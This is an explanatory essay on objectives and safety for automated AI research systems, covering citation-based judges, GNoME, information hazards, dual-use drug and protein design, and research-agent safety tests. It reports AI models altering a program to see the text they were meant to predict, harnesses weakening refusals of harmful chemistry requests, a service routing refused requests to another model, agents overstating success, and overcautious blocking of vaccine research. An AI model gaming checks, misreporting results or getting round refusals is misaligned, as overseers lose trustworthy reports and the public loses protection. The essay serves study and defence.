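| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Review scores at a machine-learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Citations, biology preprints | 65.0% | 70.6% |

The result for 2025 matters most, because none of those papers was in the training data. But all these tests leave out close comparisons, so they are easier than a funder's choice between two respectable proposals. In the main test, the more cited paper had at least twice as many citations as the other and at least 32 more. In the test on review scores, the typical gap was about 6 points on a 10-point scale.

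The evidence for the second model is weaker. Three other language models, deciding by vote, rated its ideas as having more potential impact than those of the same model before training 81.5% of the time. But when Tong and colleagues trained the model using a judge with no citation training, the figure was still 73.0%. Since 50% would mean no improvement, most of the gain came from optimizing for a language model's preferences rather than from the judge's citation training. The three voters also judged the trained model's ideas against their own, and it beat GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 but lost to Gemini 3 Pro.

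Nobody carried out any of the ideas, so the study does not show whether they were correct, whether they would have worked, whether anyone would have found them useful, or even whether they would have attracted citations. The judge's assessments call for particular caution because it learned from abstracts of finished papers, whose writers had to do the research before they could describe the results. A model that proposes an idea can write an attractive abstract for research that would fail.

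### What happened when people carried out AI ideas

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) ran this kind of test on a different set of ideas. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea about language processing. A language model had produced 24 of the ideas, and human experts the other 19. Without knowing the source of their idea, the recruits spent an average of 103 hours each on experiments and a short paper. Then 58 experts, who also didn't know the source, reviewed the papers. The table compares the papers' average scores, out of 10, with those other reviewers had given the ideas beforehand.

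| | Novelty | Excitement | Effectiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ideas, before | 4.91 | 4.40 | 4.83 | 4.60 |
| Human ideas, after | 4.90 | 4.48 | 4.78 | 3.97 |
| AI ideas, before | 5.78 | 5.65 | 6.00 | 5.38 |
| AI ideas, after | 4.73 | 3.90 | 4.13 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas before people tried them, but lost that lead afterward. Their scores fell significantly more on all four measures. They also ended up lower on all four, but with only 43 projects, that final difference could be due to chance. The AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which many models have since surpassed, so the drop may be smaller today. The general lesson that rewarding ideas for looking good may not produce ideas that work is likely to hold for longer.

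The obvious remedy is to reward results instead. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns a model's ideas into code, runs the experiments and returns a benchmark score. One task was to find a better way of training a small model to solve mathematics problems. The starting method reached 48.0% accuracy, and a search that repeatedly built on the best ideas so far found one that reached 69.4%. The best student in a Stanford course that had set the same task reached 68.8%. On a second task, the search cut the time to train a small language model from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, although the best human solution took 2.1.

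They then used the scores as rewards to train the model that proposed the ideas. Its ideas improved on average, but its best idea did not, because the model settled on a few simple changes that were easy to implement. This is a poor result for research, where one excellent idea is usually worth more than many slightly better ones. They also had to close a loophole, because during development models had several times altered the program in a way that let it see the text it was supposed to predict.

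*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) trains models mainly on predictions of how experiments would turn out. This requires fewer expensive real experiments, but a model trained this way could learn to propose experiments whose results the predictor overestimates.

### Why citations diverge from value

A citation shows that somebody found a paper worth mentioning. This is connected with value, but other things affect it too.

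Citations depend partly on fashion. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that natural science papers that use AI receive 98.7% more citations a year than those that don't. Some of the papers that use AI may well be better. But a system trained to maximize citations would learn to add AI to a project even when the project didn't need it.

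Citation counts also depend on the size of a field. A useful method in a field with 10,000 researchers can collect far more citations than an equally useful one in a field with 100. Tong and colleagues correct for this by comparing papers only within a subfield. This is sensible, but it means their judge is never trained to compare malaria research with optics, which is the harder choice for anyone dividing a budget.

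Prestige can also reinforce itself, because researchers notice and cite work that is already famous. The sociologist Robert Merton called this the Matthew effect. Citations to AI papers are especially concentrated. Hao and colleagues report that about 22% of the papers receive 80% of the citations. On a scale from 0, where all papers are cited equally, to 1, where a single paper gets every citation, AI papers score 0.754 and other papers 0.690. But prestige does not explain everything. Tong and colleagues also tested their judge on 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer scientist, and training still improved its accuracy.

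Finally, recognition can be slow. In 1982 Dan Shechtman observed a crystal pattern that the accepted theory ruled out. As Bisht and colleagues recount, other scientists were hostile for several years, and his Nobel Prize came 29 years after the discovery. Defining impact as a sum over all future years allows for such cases, but nobody can train a model on citations that do not exist yet. The counts for the 2025 papers date from July 2026, when even the oldest had been out for less than 19 months, and Mendel's work on peas would have looked like a failure at that age.

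### Conference acceptance as a target

Conference decisions come sooner than citations and give a clear yes or no. Sakana AI's 2024 release of the AI Scientist included an automated reviewer, a language model that scored papers by a leading conference's guidelines. The company reported that this reviewer scored some of the system's papers above the conference's acceptance threshold. Human reviewers assessed the workshop papers from the 2025 version instead.

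Thais and colleagues object that acceptance rates are social byproducts of science and do not measure discovery or understanding. Reviewers mostly judge the text, and they miss things. Thais and colleagues cite an analysis that found more than 100 invented references in 51 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

According to research cited in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), automated reviewers focus too much on technical validity and less on novelty than experts do. A system trained to score well with them would therefore probably write competent papers with little new in them.

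Volume makes the problem worse. Acceptance worked as a signal partly because papers took a lot of work to write. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a person who spends six months writing one will probably have it rejected. A system that submits 20 has a chance of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, of getting at least one accepted, even though its research is no better.

### GNoME's crystals

GNoME, a materials science system, is the clearest case of a system that did very well by its own measure but much less well by other people's. In November 2023, Google DeepMind (2023) announced that GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, 380,000 of which the company considered the most stable. GNoME had learned from existing physics calculations to estimate whether a crystal would be stable. It checked its most promising candidates with a slower calculation and learned from the results.

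The chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, proposed three tests that a predicted material should pass. Chemists should be able to make it, it should be more than a trivial variation on a known compound, and there should be some evidence that it is useful. They found "scant evidence" of compounds that passed all three:

- **Use.** More than 18,000 of the stable predictions contain promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements that exist only in minute quantities. Another 23,529 contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium. Together these make up about 11% of the list.
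- **Novelty.** They picked ten predictions at random and matched every one to a structure already in the standard database.
- **Credibility.** Some metals, such as terbium and samarium, are so similar that their atoms mix at random in a real crystal. GNoME's calculations assume a temperature of absolute zero and give each metal its own fixed positions. The result looks like a new compound with an unusual structure, when in a laboratory it would probably be a mixture with a familiar one.

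The last problem seems to be widespread. According to a 2025 feature in Nature, the chemist Johannes Margraf and colleagues used a later model to estimate that 80–84% of the materials predicted to be stable would be disordered in reality.

DeepMind told The Register that it stood by "all claims" in its paper, Silicon Republic reported. Its best evidence is that other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted structures. This strongly suggests that many predictions are credible, but it does not show that the compounds are useful. Ekin Dogus Cubuk, a lead author of the GNoME paper, accepts that many of the predicted ordered structures will probably turn out to be disordered. He told Nature that the tool is mainly meant to point researchers toward compounds worth investigating.

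On that more modest description, the two sides largely agree. Cheetham and Seshadri call the underlying approach sound and expect the list to contain some truly new compounds. They object mostly to the claim of "an order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity". Stability was a reasonable first filter, since a compound that falls apart is rarely useful. The problem was counting every crystal that passed the filter as a discovery.

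GNoME also shows how citations can mislead. *AI makes mistakes with duplicate structures that haunt crystallography databases* reports that after two years the GNoME paper had about 1,000 citations and faced calls for retraction, because critics say many of its crystals duplicate known ones. Cheetham and Seshadri's critique is one of the papers that cite it, and it adds as much to the citation count as a paper praising the work would.

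### More papers on fewer topics

GNoME is a single system, but Hao and colleagues looked for a similar drift across the natural sciences. They used 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to recognize from titles and abstracts which papers used AI, and checked its classifications against experts' labels. The model identified 310,957 such papers, or 0.75% of the total.

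Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. Early-career scientists who used AI began leading research projects after an average of 7.33 years, compared with 8.70 years for those who did not.

To measure the range of topics, the researchers turned each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They took samples of papers and measured the distance from each sample's center to its farthest paper. This distance was typically 4.63% shorter for AI papers. The gap appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of some 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to engage with one another, which suggests that many separate groups were working on the same popular problem.

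The most likely explanation is the availability of data. AI use was more common in topics with abundant data, but almost unrelated to a topic's funding or earlier impact. Questions about the origins of natural phenomena tend to have little data, so they may be neglected.

These results fit the idea that scientists follow rewards, but Hao and colleagues say that they cannot fully establish cause and effect, and more productive scientists may adopt new tools sooner. The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers, so it does not show that science as a whole covers fewer topics than it would have without AI. AI papers may add to other research instead of replacing it. Most of the period studied also predates language models.

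AI does not have to narrow science. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) studied what happened after AlphaFold 2 gave researchers hundreds of thousands of predicted protein structures in July 2021. Basic research on proteins that previously had no known structure rose by 15–40% relative to research on proteins that had one, though they have so far found no such shift in early drug development. In this case, AI supplied missing data, and researchers moved toward neglected subjects. AI may well narrow science, however, when it is rewarded for quick success with existing data.

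Systems that propose ideas could narrow research further. Bisht and colleagues asked 12 leading models from four providers to generate hypotheses in two natural sciences and found that their answers converged. If thousands of laboratories take advice from such models and then train new ones on the resulting citations, a topic could keep gaining popularity simply because it was already popular.

### Is a flawed signal better than none?

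Experts are not reliable judges of ideas either. In the 2025 study by Si and colleagues, experts' scores for an idea before it was carried out were mostly only weakly related to its scores afterward. AI-generated ideas that had seemed more exciting at first tended to be rated less exciting after they were carried out. The sample was small and the later scores were also opinions, but the results count against expert review of proposals, which most funders rely on.

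The study paid researchers $20 an hour and a $600 bonus, or about $2,700 per idea before computing costs. At that price, a system that produces thousands of ideas cannot try them all and needs a cheaper way to choose among them. Citations at least combine the judgments of many people who could read the finished work, so some individual mistakes cancel out. The citation-trained judge also predicted review scores well, which suggests that it had learned something broader than citation habits.

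This is a convincing case for using such a judge to screen ideas, but a much less convincing one for using it to train a system. The judge's mistakes do little harm in screening, but a system trained to get favorable judgments is likely to exploit those mistakes, as Goodhart's law predicts. Experts also make mistakes, but different experts make different ones, so they are harder to exploit than a single fixed model.

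A designer can also check whether the score still predicts how well ideas turn out by carrying out 20 high-scoring ideas and 20 low-scoring ones and comparing the results. This would cost roughly $106,000 at the study's rates, and probably much less now that agents can do most of the engineering. If the two groups turned out equally well, the designer would know to stop relying on the score.

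## True findings that are dangerous to have or to publish

The scores described so far all give a system credit for a discovery, and none of them is reduced if somebody could use the discovery to kill people. In *Unacceptable Images*, Kitcher imagines research showing that cooking the right mix of broccoli, bananas and bluefish sets off an explosion far larger than the Hiroshima bomb. The finding would be true and very surprising. Kitcher thinks that even people who regard science as morally neutral might agree that nobody should look for it.

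The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such dangers information hazards. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines one as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. His long list includes film spoilers and embarrassing secrets, but four kinds bear directly on research:

- **Data hazards** come from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
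- **Idea hazards** come from a general idea without the details. Just knowing that a nuclear bomb is possible makes it more likely that someone will succeed in building one.
- **Attention hazards** arise when someone points out which of many known facts are the most dangerous.
- **Development hazards** come from the progress of a whole field. Many physicists who studied the atom for the joy of discovery later found that they had helped to make nuclear weapons possible.

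A research system can create an attention hazard without discovering anything. Someone who wants to do harm has to search through many methods for an effective one, and a well-organized literature review could make that search much shorter. A rule that lets a system repeat anything already in print would therefore fail to address this risk.

### Investigating, recording and publishing

In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that splitting uranium released more neutrons than it used up, so a chain reaction could cause an enormous explosion. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) recount that he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which started Britain's bomb project.

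Rotblat could keep a finding to himself while he decided what to do with it. An automated system that goes from a question to a finished paper may never pause for that, so its designers have to separate three decisions.

People decide whether to investigate when they know least about what the research will find, but of the three decisions, only this one can stop a dangerous finding from existing. Rotblat hardly had to decide whether to record his work, but software agents normally leave logs, which other agents may read. King wants AI scientists to keep logs so that auditors can detect misuse. But a complete log of dangerous work contains everything in that work, so access to the log needs limits too.

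Besides publishing a finding in full or withholding it, researchers can delay the paper, leave out the method, share the paper only with people they have vetted, or first warn those who can fix the problem. King recommends controlling the release of "exceptionally dangerous procedural information" in proportion to the danger.

### When biased readers make honest research harmful

Weapons are the obvious danger, but Kitcher argues that research can also harm people because of how others interpret it. He describes a society in which one group has worse lives than most, partly because people used to believe that its members were naturally unsuited to certain roles. In public almost everyone now rejects this belief, but traces of it remain. Scientists then propose to study whether it is true. The argument has five premises:

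1. If the evidence seems to support the old belief, people will partly return to it. If the evidence seems to count against it, attitudes will hardly improve.
2. A return of the belief would make the group's lives worse, for example because governments would cut programs that help its members. Evidence against the belief would bring them no notable benefit.
3. People give the belief more credence than the evidence warrants.
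4. The research will probably be inconclusive, so that a careful judge would give the belief a probability of about 0.5.
5. The bias is so strong that most people will treat this inconclusive evidence as close to proof.

The group can then lose from the research but cannot gain from it. Kitcher adds that people should not do what they can expect to make life worse for those already badly off, and concludes that scientists ought not to do the research. The resulting paper could still be correct throughout, including where it calls the evidence inconclusive.

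John Stuart Mill is usually cited to defend free inquiry, but Kitcher thinks Mill's principles support him here. Mill valued free expression mainly because it helps people choose how to live, and research that persuades a group of its own inferiority can leave its members less free to do so.

Kitcher suspects that some research on race, sex and ability meets all five conditions. His evidence is strongest for the third. Claims of natural inequality, from nineteenth-century skull measurement to later studies of heredity and intelligence, repeatedly won wide acceptance before critics showed how little evidence supported them. He concedes that showing the first two conditions hold would take a lot of detailed sociological work.

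Kitcher argues that the same reasoning does not condemn Galileo and Darwin. He says almost everyone in their societies rejected their conclusions, so the bias worked against them and the third premise is false in their cases.

Defenders of free inquiry also say that nobody can predict what research will lead to. Kitcher would abandon research only where the harm is clear. This is reasonable, but someone still has to judge whether the harm is clear, and Kitcher expects scientists who are drawn to these subjects to find reasons why his premises don't apply to their work.

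Kitcher himself makes the best case against a ban. If a government prohibited research on race and intelligence, many people would conclude that it was hiding an unwelcome truth, and the researchers could present themselves as heirs of Galileo. He thinks withdrawing public funds would probably backfire in the same way. This is a problem for anyone who writes rules for a widely used model, because a company whose model refuses the topic for millions of users comes much closer to banning it than a scientist who quietly picks another topic.

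Other philosophers reject Kitcher's argument. *Contemporary Nativism, Scientific Texture, and the Moral Limits of Free Inquiry* (2022) holds that some of the argument's key premises are unconvincing. *Two Millian Arguments* contrasts it with Helen Longino's view that a community can overcome bias by openly criticizing hypotheses and the assumptions behind them. The history Kitcher cites partly supports both sides, because critics exposed the errors, but only after many people had accepted them.

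Ignorance can also harm the people the argument is meant to protect. If doctors never studied whether a drug works differently in one ethnic group, members of that group could get worse treatment. Kitcher's second premise fails here because the group has something to gain from the research. His argument therefore seems to work only for a narrow class of studies, and a system that avoided every sensitive question about disadvantaged groups would be misusing it.

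### A drug search in reverse

Software that designs drugs usually scores a molecule lower if it is likely to be toxic. To prepare for an arms-control conference in Switzerland, the company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reversed this part of the scoring, so that its program rewarded toxicity. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), the program generated 40,000 molecules within hours. The company did not make any of these molecules, which included a known nerve agent and new ones that appeared to be even more toxic.

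*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out that the study showed how easily someone can redirect such a search, not that the new molecules are toxic. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) was unimpressed, because the world already had plenty of chemical warfare agents. That is a fair reply to the idea that the study revealed a new kind of threat, but the software is still a worry because it needed only a small change.

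The researchers had worked on drug discovery for decades and said that misuse had never occurred to them. They published a commentary but withheld operational details. They also briefed the White House's science office, as Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports. Among other things, they recommended letting people use such models through a controlled online interface, with the code and data available on request.

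### Redesigned proteins

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check orders against known proteins of concern. In 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft, working with the protein designer David Baker, used AI to produce altered versions of a known toxin's genetic code. The Tech (2025) reports that virtually all the versions passed the checks of four DNA companies. A biosecurity official from the US National Security Council read the resulting paper at a workshop and advised the researchers not to distribute it.

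The full study appeared in *Science* in October 2025. By then, a larger team had worked with the companies to improve the screening software, according to *The Paraphrase Project*. GlobalSpec reports that the updated tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences. Because the sequences were computer predictions, nobody knows how well the proteins would have worked.

In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) then gave four updated screening tools a harder test. Two did well without changes, and the other two improved after upgrades. He still thinks developing alternatives is urgent because AI design tools keep changing.

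### Safety tests of research agents

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, but a research agent adds a harness, meaning the instructions, tools and other software around the model. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, tested whether models still refuse when placed in a harness. They gave 50 harmful chemistry requests to four OpenAI models, first alone and then inside each of five scientific harnesses. They made each request three times and counted it as a failure if any answer was harmful.

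GPT-5.2 failed on 2% of the plainly worded requests on its own, and on between 2% and 72% of them in the five harnesses. The table shows how much the harnesses changed each model's failure rate, in percentage points.

| Model | Smallest change | Largest change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | +70 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | +46 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −2 | +18 |
| GPT-6-Luna | −2 | 0 |

The result for GPT-6-Luna is encouraging, but it does not cover deliberate attempts to get around the model's refusals. Language models judged the answers, and no chemist checked whether the harmful ones were correct. The comparison is still good evidence for the warning in *Autonomous Research Agents* that a safety check on a chat model does not carry over to an agent built on it.

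Designers can add checks to the agent itself. *SafeScientist* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with checks at four points: when it receives a request, while its agents discuss the request, when they use a tool, and before the system releases a paper. The researchers wrote 240 risky research tasks in six fields. In some tasks the user is openly malicious or hides a harmful aim. In others the user means well but the research could go wrong, or the work itself is hazardous. Another 120 tasks test the safe use of simulated laboratory tools.

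SafeScientist's safety ratings were about 35% higher than those of earlier systems, with no loss of scientific quality. But a language model gave the ratings, and its instructions resembled those of SafeScientist's own ethics reviewer. The system may therefore have scored well partly because it was built to pass a similar review.

Checks on single steps can also miss a danger that arises only when the steps are combined, so *SciTrace* (2026) examines whole sequences of tool use. Such checks will matter more as agents gain access to laboratories. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) warns that Sakana AI's system, the AI Scientist, could inadvertently create dangerous substances if someone asked it to find new biological materials and connected it to an automated laboratory.

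### How companies and governments screen research

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described misuse that the company had disrupted over the previous eight months. Five cases involved work that could have supported biological weapons. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that researchers in two of these cases wanted help with gain-of-function research, which alters a pathogen to give it new or stronger properties.

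An automated classifier once flagged a request to draft a grant proposal about chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. WDBO reports that Anthropic said the research could lead to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus. According to Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, the company told reporters that vaccine research can look much like weapons research and that it had erred on the side of caution.

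Safeguards also often get in the way of harmless biology, according to experts interviewed for NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026). And a refusal protects the public only if other companies refuse too. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that one group used a service that automatically passed rejected requests to another company's model.

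Anthropic blocked the five cases voluntarily. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, objects that no legal guardrails back up such decisions. AI companies in the United States voluntarily consult federal officials about risks, although more and more people want the government to review new models. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) adds that current biosecurity policy does not address the combination of capable agents and remotely operated laboratories. King proposes filling some of these gaps by requiring human approval for high-risk experiments and limiting what an AI scientist can buy or make by itself.

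### Penalties and constraints

A designer can build harm into an objective in two ways. A penalty subtracts expected harm from a project's value:

score = value − (chance of harm × size of harm)

Suppose a project is worth 50 points and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing 1,000,000 points of harm. The expected harm is 100 points, so the project scores −50 and the system rejects it. If the system underestimates the chance as 1 in 100,000, it calculates an expected harm of 10, scores the project at 40, and approves it.

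A system that compares thousands of projects will also tend to choose those whose harm it has underestimated most, because they get the best scores. Better estimates would help, but *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines how far current tests of AI models are from estimating real-world risk. The drug-discovery study shows another weakness. A system needs a good model of harm to penalize harm, and anyone who can change the sign of the penalty can use the same model to look for harm.

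A constraint instead forbids a class of work, such as making a virus spread more easily, whatever benefits the work promises. The system does not have to estimate how many people might die. But someone has to define the class, and a narrow definition lets through slightly different projects with the same danger, while a broad one stops vaccine research.

Some constraints use a threshold instead of a list. LawZero's guardrail withholds predictions that are too risky to release. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes a system that cancels a request and alerts human overseers if the predicted harm is too high. A threshold depends on the same uncertain predictions as a penalty, and it also treats similar cases very differently. If the threshold is 1%, a project with a 0.9% chance of disaster passes with no penalty, while one with a 1.1% chance is stopped.

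It seems best to use constraints for harms that nobody could undo, such as a pandemic, and penalties for smaller ones. People can then review the cases near the boundary. SafeScientist allows for this to some extent, because its first check can label a request "warning" when the research is risky but still worth exploring.

### Recognizing dangerous knowledge

Both methods rely on a screen that can identify dangerous findings. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre says that DNA companies look for known proteins of concern, and that predicting new ones is a significant challenge for the future. This is a particular problem for research systems, because their purpose is to find things that are not yet known.

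Even a very accurate screen will raise many false alarms if dangerous requests are rare. Suppose 100 of a million requests are dangerous, and the screen catches 97% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag 97 dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. Human reviewers who see so many false alarms may start to approve requests without much thought.

The screen can itself be an information hazard, because a detailed list of forbidden results would show an adversary where to look. Bostrom also warns that clumsy attempts to hide an idea can make it seem more valuable. Developers therefore have a reason to keep some details of a screen secret, although this makes it harder for outsiders to find the screen's mistakes.

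### When anyone can publish

Suppose several laboratories have independently made the same dangerous discovery, and each will publish it only if publication seems to do more good than harm. They all want what is best for the world, but their estimates differ. One optimistic laboratory is enough to make the discovery public. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. If each of *N* laboratories has a probability *p* of wrongly judging that publication would be beneficial, the probability that at least one of them publishes is

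1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

In their example, the true value of publishing is −1 and the laboratories' errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each laboratory then has about a 16% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that at least one laboratory publishes is about 50% with four laboratories, 82% with ten and 97% with 20.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, which is unlikely for copies of one model. The assumption fits better when agents are built on different companies' models, or when one company rejects a user's request and the user takes it to another.

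Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies:

- **Share information.** The laboratories can compare their evidence before anyone acts, although sharing the evidence may itself spread the danger.
- **Demand a wider margin.** Each laboratory can publish only if the benefit looks well above zero. In one version of the model, the best threshold for four laboratories is a full standard deviation.
- **Defer to the group.** The laboratories can follow a vote or an institution. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different sources, and they resumed it under guidelines from a conference at Asilomar the following year.

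The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse when any one of several judges can block a project, because the most pessimistic judge then decides. SafeScientist rejects a request if either of two automatic checkers objects. If each checker wrongly rejects 5% of harmless requests, and they err independently, together they reject almost 10%. Adding more and more vetoes will eventually stop a good deal of useful research.

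*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that history favors people who acted without permission. Bostrom and colleagues concede that many advances came from dissidents, and that by their principle, Daniel Ellsberg might have been wrong to leak the Pentagon Papers. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies discouraged independent action more than modern science does. Their reply is most convincing for discoveries that could cause an irreversible disaster, because a single failure could then outweigh many successes.

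### The case for openness

Although Bostrom's typology classifies information hazards, he thinks the best response to one is often to do nothing, because information may be so beneficial that society still invests too little in finding and sharing it. He also cites Arthur Kantrowitz's argument that secrecy gives power to insiders, who then have a personal reason to defend it. An AI company that keeps its findings secret for safety may also gain a commercial advantage, so outsiders have reason to ask for evidence of the danger.

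Publication also helps people defend themselves. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that AI's potential to improve biosecurity deserves at least as much attention as its threats. DNA companies could not have fixed their screening software if nobody had looked for its weaknesses. Delaying publication until the software had improved gave defenders a head start, and publishing afterward let others check and extend the work.

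This approach works best when defenders can act quickly. A company can update its software within months, but a method for making a virus more contagious could remain dangerous for years while researchers develop a vaccine and health services deliver it. The case for publishing is therefore much stronger for a flaw in a screening tool than for such a method.

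## When to assert a finding, and how true reports mislead

Most findings are safe to publish, but a research system still has to decide whether the evidence for each one is good enough. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot decide this without judging how bad a mistake would be. Evidence never makes a hypothesis about the world certain, so anyone who accepts one has decided that the remaining doubt is small enough. In Rudner's example, people should want much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers use the term "inductive risk" for the risk of harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

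### The cost of each mistake

Suppose that wrongly asserting a hypothesis costs *a*, wrongly withholding it costs *b*, and a correct decision costs nothing. If the hypothesis has probability *p*, asserting it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *a*, and withholding it has an expected cost of *p* × *b*. Asserting is cheaper when

*p* > *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

If a false claim does nine times as much harm as a missed truth, then *a* = 9, *b* = 1 and the threshold is 0.9. If the two harms are equal, it is 0.5. If missing the truth is nine times worse, it falls to 0.1, which may be appropriate for a warning that a town's water is contaminated. Levi's rule also treats acceptance as a gamble, but his inquirer weighs truth against information, whereas *a* and *b* here include harm to other people. A system cannot find the values of *a* and *b* in its data.

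Heather Douglas, a philosopher of science, extended Rudner's argument to earlier stages of research. One of her examples is a study of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which ones showed tumors. Before anyone calculates a probability, a pathologist has to decide whether to count borderline cases as tumors. Counting them raises more false alarms but misses fewer real dangers.

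### Could a system just report probabilities?

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses instead of accepting or rejecting them, and leave the decisions to the people who have to act. One reason is that a single hypothesis can affect many decisions. If a laboratory tests whether a batch of vaccine is free of live virus, the right threshold for accepting that it is depends on whether the vaccine will go to children or to animals, and the laboratory may not know. LawZero's Scientist AI follows Jeffrey's approach, since its Predictor returns only probabilities.

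Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.8 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.8, so the problem remains. Jeffrey could answer that having a degree of confidence is different from accepting a claim about it. Douglas's point is harder to avoid because a probability of cancer depends on how many tumors the pathologists counted. A system that outputs 0.8 has already decided which data to discard and how to treat unclear cases. It could report how the probability changes under other choices, but it could not list every choice.

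The reported probabilities also have to be accurate. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, tested this with simulated financial data. Each agent received 700 months of investment returns and eight other series that might help predict them. It had to build a forecasting model and decide whether the model would beat the historical average. In 110 of the datasets, none of the eight series helped predict the returns.

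Nobody told the agents how much evidence to require. The four agents wrongly reported success in 16–44% of the datasets without a predictor, compared with 8% for a conventional statistical test. The three commercial agents also gave a probability that their model would win. They reported success exactly when that probability was at least 0.5, which is the right threshold only if reporting a false success is as bad as missing a real one. When they reported success, they gave average probabilities of 59–69%, but their models won only 35–48% of the time. A reader who followed Jeffrey's advice and relied on the probabilities would have been too confident.

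### One sentence about evidence

Liu then added one sentence to the instructions, telling the agents to report success only if they would reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% significance level, taking into account everything they had tried. At that level, a test should wrongly find predictability in no more than 5% of cases where there is none.

The table shows the results without and with the sentence. Detections are from 80 other datasets, each with one weak but real predictor. The last two columns show the total of all mistakes, weighted by seriousness following Rudner's reasoning, in an invented case with 100 datasets of each kind. The first of these columns uses *a* = *b* = 1, and the second uses *a* = 9 and *b* = 1.

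| Agent | False positives | Detections | Cost, equal harms | Cost, false claims nine times worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% → 3% | 74% → 45% | 60 → 58 | 332 → 82 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% → 0% | 59% → 6% | 61 → 94 | 221 → 94 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% → 1% | 71% → 15% | 70 → 86 | 398 → 94 |

If false claims are much worse than missed truths, the sentence greatly improves the results of all three agents. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it makes almost no difference to Opus's results and makes the other two agents' results worse. Sol and Terra also missed more real predictors than they had to. A conventional test with a 1% false-positive rate would have detected about 25% of the real predictors, compared with 6% for Sol and 15% for Terra.

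Designers who tell a system to "be rigorous" may therefore get a threshold that nobody chose and that varies between models. It seems better to tell the system how bad each kind of error is, or what error rate is acceptable, and then measure how it responds on data with known answers.

### How true sentences mislead

A threshold helps only if readers know what the evidence was. Suppose a system runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level, and there is nothing to find in any of them. The chance of at least one "significant" result is

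1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The system can then leave out the other 19 tests and report that one with its correct p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real effect. Every sentence in the report may be true, but readers will assume this was the test the researchers set out to run.

The omission can greatly change what readers should believe. Suppose one hypothesis in five is true. If a system plans a single test that detects 80% of real effects, a result significant at the 5% level makes the hypothesis 80% likely. Now suppose the system tries 20 independent analyses and reports a significant one in the same words. Even if a real effect would always show up in at least one of them, the probability is only about 28%.

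Readers can correct for multiple tests if they know how many were run, but a selective report leaves that number out. The simplest correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each then needs a p-value below 0.0025 instead of 0.05, which brings the chance of any false alarm back to about 5%.

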